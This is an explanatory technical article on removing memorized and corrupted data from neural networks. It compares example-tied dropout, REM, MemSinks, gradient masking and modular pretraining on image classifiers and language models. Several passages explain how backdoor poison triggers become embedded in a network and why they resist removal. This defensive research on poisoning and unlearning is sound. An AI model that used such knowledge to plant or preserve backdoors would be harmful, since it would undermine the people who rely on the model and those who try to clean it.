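For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, example-tied dropout healed 57.0% of the corrupted pictures, averaged over the three corruptions, compared with 35.3% for an ordinary network. Both networks were half the full capacity in use. Example-tied dropout had slightly lower utility, at 88.0% compared with 89.9%. An ordinary network at full capacity had a utility of 90.9% but healed only 15.2%.

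Some of the benefit of example-tied dropout comes from using a smaller network, which has less capacity to memorize. Schoepf and colleagues found that very small ordinary networks nearly solved the problem of random wrong labels but classified new pictures much worse. At comparable sizes, example-tied dropout was clearly better at removing corruptions of low and medium regularity. It also avoids the need to search for a network size small enough to prevent memorization but large enough to be useful.

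The lower utility suggests that the 2023 rise in test accuracy would not always hold in a comparison with an ordinary network. The two results are compatible because Maini and colleagues mislabeled 10% of the training pictures, while Schoepf and colleagues corrupted only 2%, and removing memorization can help more when there are more errors to remove.

Schoepf and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the difference between the network in training and in use. In the layer of 100 channels, the 40 generalization channels always had 12 others active beside them during training, but have to work without them afterward. This is a form of co-adaptation. The loss can be far worse in other settings. Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2025) found in *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* that example-tied dropout eliminated memorization in small transformer models trained on number sequences,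 but left accuracy at 41.6%, compared with 97.0% for an ordinary model.

Example-tied dropout made almost no difference for a vision transformer on SVHN. It healed 59.9% of the corrupted pictures, compared with 59.4% for an ordinary network of the same size, probably because there was little memorization to remove. Schoepf and colleagues note that this transformer resisted corruptions of low and medium regularity better than ResNet-9 did. A network with a utility of 86% that learned none of the wrong labels in two tasks and always produced the trigger's label in the third would heal about 57% on average, close to the observed results. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether example-tied dropout works in transformers.

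### Why poison triggers survive

Neither example-tied dropout nor a smaller network made any real difference to poison triggers. When many pictures carry the same pattern and the same label, they all change the generalization neurons in the same direction. The network learns that the pattern means "class 0" much as it learns that wings suggest a bird. Each memorization channel is trained on only about a fifth of the poisoned pictures. The network therefore stores the association in the generalization neurons, where it remains after the memorization neurons are switched off.

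Example-tied dropout fails on poisoned pictures because it is designed to remove what is peculiar to single examples, whether harmful or useful, and to keep what many examples share. If an experimenter removes one of 1,000 poisoned pictures, the other 999 are enough to teach the network its label, so the picture is not memorized by the leave-one-out test's definition.

Schoepf and colleagues tested this explanation by training a network with generalization and memorization neurons as before, but giving all of the corrupted pictures the same mask. The memorization neurons then captured the trigger, which shows that the random masks had kept them from doing so. To assign the shared mask, the researchers had to know every corrupted picture before training began, which nobody would in practice.

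### Redirecting corruption after training

Their remedy, Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM), uses a common mask after training, when someone has discovered at least some of the corrupted pictures. It starts from a network trained in the ordinary way and has four steps:

1. Expand the network by adding channels with random weights to its layers.
2. Remove the corruption from the original channels by raising the error on the discovered pictures until the network gives fewer than 20% of them their corrupted label. This step uses no other training data, and it damages the network's general performance.
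3. Repair the damage by training the expanded network on the whole training set, while redirecting the corruption into the new channels. All of the discovered pictures share one mask in these channels, and every other picture gets its own random mask. A second term in the training objective continues to push the corruption out of the original channels.
4. Drop the new channels.

The third step addresses a problem that causes many unlearning methods to fail. Repairing a network requires ordinary training data, which still contain the corrupted pictures that nobody has found. If the corruption is a poison trigger, a few of these pictures are enough for the network to relearn it. Even training a new network without the discovered pictures healed only 53.6% on average, less than example-tied dropout, which needs no list of corrupted pictures. REM redirects the corruption into removable neurons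 during the repair.

A common mask would be risky in a network trained from scratch, because the shared channels might also learn useful features, which the network would lose when those channels were dropped. In REM, the original channels already hold those features, so the new channels are less likely to learn them.

Schoepf and colleagues applied REM to a poisoned ResNet-9 after half of the poisoned pictures had been identified. At first, the original channels gave 99% of the poisoned pictures their corrupted label. After five epochs of unlearning, this had fallen to about 10%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. The expanded network still gave the corrupted labels, because the response to the trigger had moved into the channels that REM then drops.

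Across the three corruptions and discovery rates from 10% to 100%, REM healed an average of 81.2% of the corrupted pictures in the half-capacity ResNet-9, with an average utility of 90.5%. The removal method from the second step, used without repair, healed 64.8% with a utility of 87.6%. In the vision transformer, REM healed 84.7%. Applying REM to a ResNet-9 already trained with example-tied dropout healed slightly more (83.3%) but reduced utility to 88.1%.

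Most of REM's improvement over the removal method alone came from repairing the network while continuing to remove the corruption. A version that did this without redirecting the corruption still healed 77.3%, with a utility of 90.4%.

REM needs access to the full training set and some corrupted pictures to start from, and it took about 11% as long as the original training. It did worse in a full-capacity ResNet-9, where it healed 65.4%. Undiscovered corrupted pictures have random masks, which overlap the common mask only by chance, so the new channels capture them imperfectly. A version given a full list of the corrupted pictures did better, and Schoepf and colleagues see improved masks as the main way to close that gap.

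## Tying neurons to repeated text in language models

Maini and colleagues designed example-tied dropout for labeled pictures. A language model instead learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it, and it memorizes text, especially text that occurs many times in its training data. To detect memorization, researchers prompt the model with the start of a training passage and check whether it continues the passage word for word, or they compare its loss (the average error of its next-token predictions) on the passage with its loss on new text of the same kind. A much lower loss on the training passage is a sign of memorization.

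Predicting a repeated story takes the same grammar and vocabulary as predicting any other story, so memorizing it doesn't conflict with what the model has otherwise learned, as memorizing a wrong label for a frog would. The memorized story is therefore harder to separate from the rest of the model.

### The first tests on text

Sakarvadia and colleagues included example-tied dropout in a comparison of 17 remedies for memorization. Three, including example-tied dropout, change how the model trains. Another three train the finished model further, and eleven search it for the neurons or weights responsible and delete them. The main test models were tiny, with four layers and either 0.8 million parameters (for number sequences) or 7.2 million (for Wikipedia text). Some training sequences contained random errors, and others contained a trigger followed by a single token repeated to the end.

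The table compares example-tied dropout with BalancedSubnet, the best of the eleven deletion methods. BalancedSubnet learns which weights to delete so that the loss rises on memorized sequences and stays low on others. The first figure in each cell is the share of corrupted sequences that the model reproduced. The second is accuracy on clean number sequences, or perplexity for Wikipedia. Higher perplexity means the model predicts new text less well.

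| Data and corruption | Ordinary training | Example-tied dropout | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, random errors | 34.7%, accuracy 97.0% | 0%, accuracy 41.6% | 0.1%, accuracy 96.1% |
| Numbers, trigger | 99.5%, accuracy 97.0% | 0.2%, accuracy 36.4% | 0%, accuracy 96.8% |
| Wikipedia, random errors | 13.1%, perplexity 56.9 | 0%, perplexity infinite | 0%, perplexity 57.2 |
| Wikipedia, trigger | 100%, perplexity 63.2 | 0%, perplexity infinite | 0%, perplexity 71.9 |

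The models with example-tied dropout memorized almost nothing because they failed to learn their task. On Wikipedia, perplexity stayed above 500 throughout training. Their low memorization is therefore not evidence that memories had collected in the removable neurons, and the trigger results don't contradict Schoepf and colleagues, who found that example-tied dropout leaves triggers in place.

It is unclear why training failed. Sakarvadia and colleagues say they tied no more than 10% of the neurons to examples, which should have left most of each network free to learn as usual. The models' size may be part of the reason, since later work found that smaller language models lose more from this kind of training.

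Deletion also worked on much larger models. In a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, BalancedSubnet cut the share of test passages the model recited from 89% to 7%, while perplexity rose from 19.5 to 22.7. These results suggest that removing memorized content after training is easier than preparing for its removal. But most of these tests used random errors and triggers, which are more like wrong labels than like the ordinary prose that language models also memorize.

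### Why ordinary prose is harder to remove

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, tested whether the kind of text matters. They trained a 344-million-parameter model on TinyStories, a collection of short synthetic children's stories. They used 20,000 stories once and 100 others 128 times each. In a second version, they attached a string of random tokens to each of the 100 repeated stories.

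They then applied two deletion methods that Sakarvadia and colleagues had also tested. One learns a mask over the neurons, and the other, integrated gradients, scores how much each neuron contributes to a prediction. Both methods harmed the model's predictions on new stories more when deleting an ordinary story than when deleting a random string. Integrated gradients removed the random strings very effectively but worked poorly on the stories. During training, the loss on the repeated stories had fallen together with the loss on new ones, whereas image classifiers fit most wrong labels after the clean examples.

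Neither method is the best available. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the mask-learning method left about twice as much memorized text as BalancedSubnet and raised perplexity more, to 27.0. Ordinary stories are harder to remove than random strings, but a better method might remove them with less damage to the model.

Ghosal and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect the difficulty. They consider a two-layer linear network, $f(x)=W_{\text{proj}}W_{\text{fc}}x$, whose weight matrices combine into a single matrix $W$. The network trains on many examples that it sees once and one that it sees repeatedly. Each input has a semantic part, which is enough to predict the examples seen once, and a noise part. The repeated example's noise part is at right angles to that of every other input. The network can store the repeated example in the noise directions alone, and deleting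 it would then leave every other prediction unchanged. It can also store the example by shifting the semantic directions it already uses, which entangles the memory with its general ability.

According to the theorem, gradient descent with squared error and vanishingly small steps does not end at the cleanly separated solution. The proof uses an earlier result that, from suitable starting weights, such training reaches the solution with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared entries in $W$. Let $\Delta$ be the change in output needed to memorize the example. Storing it in one new direction adds $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ to the sum. Spreading it over many directions adds less, just as splitting a change of 1 into ten changes of 0.1 reduces the sum of squares from 1 to 0.1. If the general solution uses $k$ directions, the entangled solution adds at most about $2\lVert\Delta\rVert^2/k$.

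The proof assumes that an entangled solution exists, that the general solution has small weights, and that $\Delta$ is at right angles to the outputs the network already produces. It rules out perfect separation in a linear network but doesn't show how entangled a memory is in a real language model.

### Gradient masking and co-adaptation

Gradient masking is meant to keep memorized text separate from language ability, which ordinary training may mix together. It sets aside some neurons for repeated text. All neurons take part in every prediction, but repeated text updates only the set-aside neurons, and all other text updates only the rest. Ghosal and colleagues tried this in the MLP layers, the fully connected layers that alternate with attention in a transformer, and deleted the set-aside neurons after training.

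It failed in two ways. Even before the deletion, the model learned more slowly than an ordinary one and had a clearly higher loss on new stories. The remaining neurons learned nothing from the repeated stories, which are useful training material and made up 39% of all the stories the model saw. The deletion then raised the loss on new stories further, and this increase grew as training went on.

The second failure is surprising because no repeated story had updated the remaining neurons. The cause is co-adaptation. Suppose the correct output for a new sentence is 1.0 and the set-aside neurons happen to contribute 0.3. The remaining neurons learn to supply the other 0.7, so the model outputs only 0.7 after the deletion.

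Ghosal and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear network in which only the second layer trains:

$$\lVert f_d(x)-\hat f(x)\rVert_2 \ge N\gamma(1-\gamma)^N c^2\lVert x\rVert_2.$$

Here $f_d$ is the network after the deletion, $\hat f$ is the same network trained without the memorized example, and $x$ is any input. $N$ is the number of training steps since the set-aside neurons last changed, and $\gamma$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The constant $c$ is the smallest dot product (a measure of similarity) between any two training inputs, and the theorem assumes it is positive.

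In their informal summary, the difference grows at least in proportion to $N$, but the bound supports this only early on. Because $(1-\gamma)^N$ shrinks as $N$ grows, the right-hand side peaks near $N=1/\gamma$ and then falls toward zero. With $\gamma=0.01$, the bound peaks at about 100 steps and guarantees almost nothing by 1,000. The actual difference need not shrink. If all inputs are the same vector of length 1, the equations behind the bound give a difference proportional to $1-(1-\gamma)^{N-1}$, which rises and then levels off once the other neurons have fully compensated for the set-aside ones.

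### Memorization sinks

Ghosal and colleagues' own method, MemSinks, applies example-tied dropout to text. Each text has an identifier, which seeds a random number generator that picks the text's mask in the MLP layers. All 128 copies of a story have the same identifier and therefore the same mask. In the TinyStories model, 70% of the 4,096 neurons in each MLP layer (about 2,867) are generalization neurons, which all texts share. Each text also activates 30% of the remaining 1,229 or so, which is about 369 neurons.

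This design avoids both failures of gradient masking. The generalization neurons learn from every text, including the repeated ones. They are also active alongside a different set of memorization neurons for each text, so they are less likely to depend on any particular set.

The generalization neurons could still memorize the repeated stories. The argument that forgetting mostly prevents this resembles Schoepf and colleagues' explanation for wrong labels. Between repetitions of a story, training on other texts partly undoes what the model learned from it, and does so faster in the generalization neurons because every text uses them. Once the memorization neurons predict the story well, its gradients become small, so the generalization neurons learn little more of it while training on other texts keeps erasing what they had learned.

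For a simplified single layer, suppose that $k$ of $N$ training steps are on the repeated text. The generalization neurons' contribution to the score of the memorized next token is at most

$$\gamma k(1-c_{\min})-\gamma(N-k)\,\epsilon\,c_{\min},$$

and the memorization neurons' contribution is at least

$$\gamma k(1-c_{\max})-\gamma(N-k)\,p\,\epsilon\,c_{\max}.$$

The first term in each expression is learning and the second is forgetting. The constants $c_{\min}$ and $c_{\max}$ are limits on the probability that the model gives any token, and $\epsilon$ measures how similarly the neurons respond to the repeated text and to other texts. The important difference is $p$, the fraction of other texts that activate the memorization neurons, which is 0.3 in the TinyStories model. The proof of the second bound has a gap because it needs the largest similarity between texts, but Ghosal and colleagues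 define $\epsilon$ as the smallest.

An experiment that repeated the same story every 40 training steps supports the general idea. Late in training, an ordinary model still went through large cycles of learning and forgetting the story. With MemSinks, the cycles were smaller and the training loss on the story stayed lower.

### How well MemSinks separates memories

With its memorization neurons removed, the MemSinks model trained on TinyStories predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model, and better than a model trained without the repeated stories. On the repeated stories, the ordinary model's loss was close to zero. The MemSinks model's loss was about 66% of that of a model that had not memorized them, so its generalization neurons still held some memory of the stories. The MemSinks model's loss on these stories was rising late in training, as expected from the forgetting argument.

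Ghosal and colleagues then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on 1 billion and 2 billion tokens. Most of this was general text, with 5,000 TinyStories documents repeated as an example of a rare kind of writing. MemSinks at least halved the gap between loss on the training stories and loss on new ones, while keeping loss on new stories close to that of ordinary training. It's still unclear whether the models could recite some of the stories, because Ghosal and colleagues measured loss and left attempts to extract the text with adversarial prompts to future work.

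The method depends on recognizing copies. In the larger models, the identifier is a hash, a number computed from all of a document's tokens, so a copy with one changed word would normally get a different mask. When Ghosal and colleagues gave repeated stories a wrong identifier 10% of the time, the separation held, but at 50% it was much weaker. Copies with different masks are memorized in the generalization neurons, as the poisoned pictures were in image classifiers. Anyone who can recognize the copies could also delete the extra ones, so MemSinks is useful mainly where repetition improves the model, as it did for these stories.

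The separation broke down when each text activated 70% of the memorization neurons, presumably because most other texts then interfere with those neurons. Smaller models also lost more accuracy on new text, although MemSinks still had a better trade-off than the two deletion methods.

### A mask for every article

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, extended the design to remove one source at a time. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles and gave each article its own mask. Each MLP layer has 500 generalization neurons and 8,000 memorization neurons, and each article's mask activates 100 of the memorization neurons. After training, the model still uses memorization neurons, selecting them with the mask of a relevant article. To unlearn an article, the operator replaces its mask with that of the most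 similar article.

After this switch, the model lost most facts that appeared only in the unlearned article and kept those that also appeared in other articles. The results were close to those of a model retrained without the article. Two unlearning methods that retrain the finished model damaged both kinds of fact at similar rates.

The researchers also ran the extraction tests missing from the MemSinks paper. They trained another model on web text and the seven Harry Potter books, with one mask for all the books. With that mask off, an automated prompt search extracted about as much of the books as it did from a model that had never seen them. When fine-tuned on part of the books, the model also learned the rest no faster than the one that had never seen them. But after a standard unlearning method, fine-tuning brought the knowledge back within 10 steps.

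In these tests the memory stayed in the weights, and anyone with the model, its mask generator and the source's identifier could switch it back on. A company that runs the model on its own servers can refuse to apply a mask. If it releases the weights, it would have to zero the article's neurons to prevent this, and other articles use those neurons too. Two masks share 1.25 neurons per layer on average, so zeroing one article's 100 neurons would affect about 72% of the other articles, mostly by one or two neurons each. That may do little harm, but Ghosal and colleagues tested only switching the memory on and off, not zeroing the neurons. Removal requests also have to match sources that the developers defined before training.

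### Removing a whole subject

Gradient masking failed on repeated stories but works better for removing a whole subject. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used a version called selective gradient masking to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. In each transformer block, they set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons. They let articles labeled as biology update only these parts, then set the parts to zero after training.

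At the same loss on general topics, the resulting model was worse at predicting biology text than models trained without the biology articles. Filtering out articles by label misses the biology in articles about other subjects. An ordinary model could have matched the final loss on general topics with only about 5% less computing. Fine-tuning took 350 steps to restore the removed biology knowledge, compared with 50 after a standard unlearning method.

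Several differences could explain why gradient masking succeeds here. The most direct is that Shilov and colleagues guarded against co-adaptation by switching off the set-aside parts during training on a tenth of the non-biology text, so the rest of the model learned to predict without them. In the TinyStories experiment, the set-aside neurons were always on.

The lost training signal also matters less, because biology was only 3.7% of the text and the rest of the model was not supposed to learn it. A subject has vocabulary and facts that recur across thousands of articles. Once the set-aside parts specialize in these, unlabeled text on the subject tends to update those parts too. Shilov and colleagues saw this in a smaller model trained on English and Spanish, where unlabeled Spanish text mainly updated the parts set aside for Spanish.

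The form of masking also differed. The TinyStories experiment largely followed an older recipe, which blocks gradients in a way that disrupts learning elsewhere in the network. When Shilov and colleagues tried that recipe on biology, the model's final losses matched those of a filtered model a fifth of the way through training. Because the two papers differ in all these respects at once, comparing them can't show which difference matters most.

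Shilov and colleagues also tested a variant that they say "closely resembles" MemSinks, and it had a worse trade-off than either their method or filtering. This result is weak evidence about MemSinks itself, because the variant uses one fixed set of neurons for all biology text and still blocks gradients. MemSinks gives each text its own mask and lets every active neuron learn from it.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a later method that addresses both of the failures seen on TinyStories. The method adds a small removable module to each MLP layer for every restricted subject. In the main experiment, a model with 800 million parameters had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. General text trained the shared parameters with one random module on in 20% of batches and every module off in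 the rest, so that the shared parameters would work with or without a module. Text on a restricted subject always updated that subject's module, and updated the shared parameters half the time.

The model did nearly as well on general text as an ordinary one. With a subject's module off, it performed on that subject about as well as a model trained without the subject's data, and this held from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. When half of the training data had no subject labels, the model's loss on the removed subjects matched that of an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. Filtering was less effective, with a loss matching that of an ordinary model 85% of the way through, because it left the unlabeled text in the training data.
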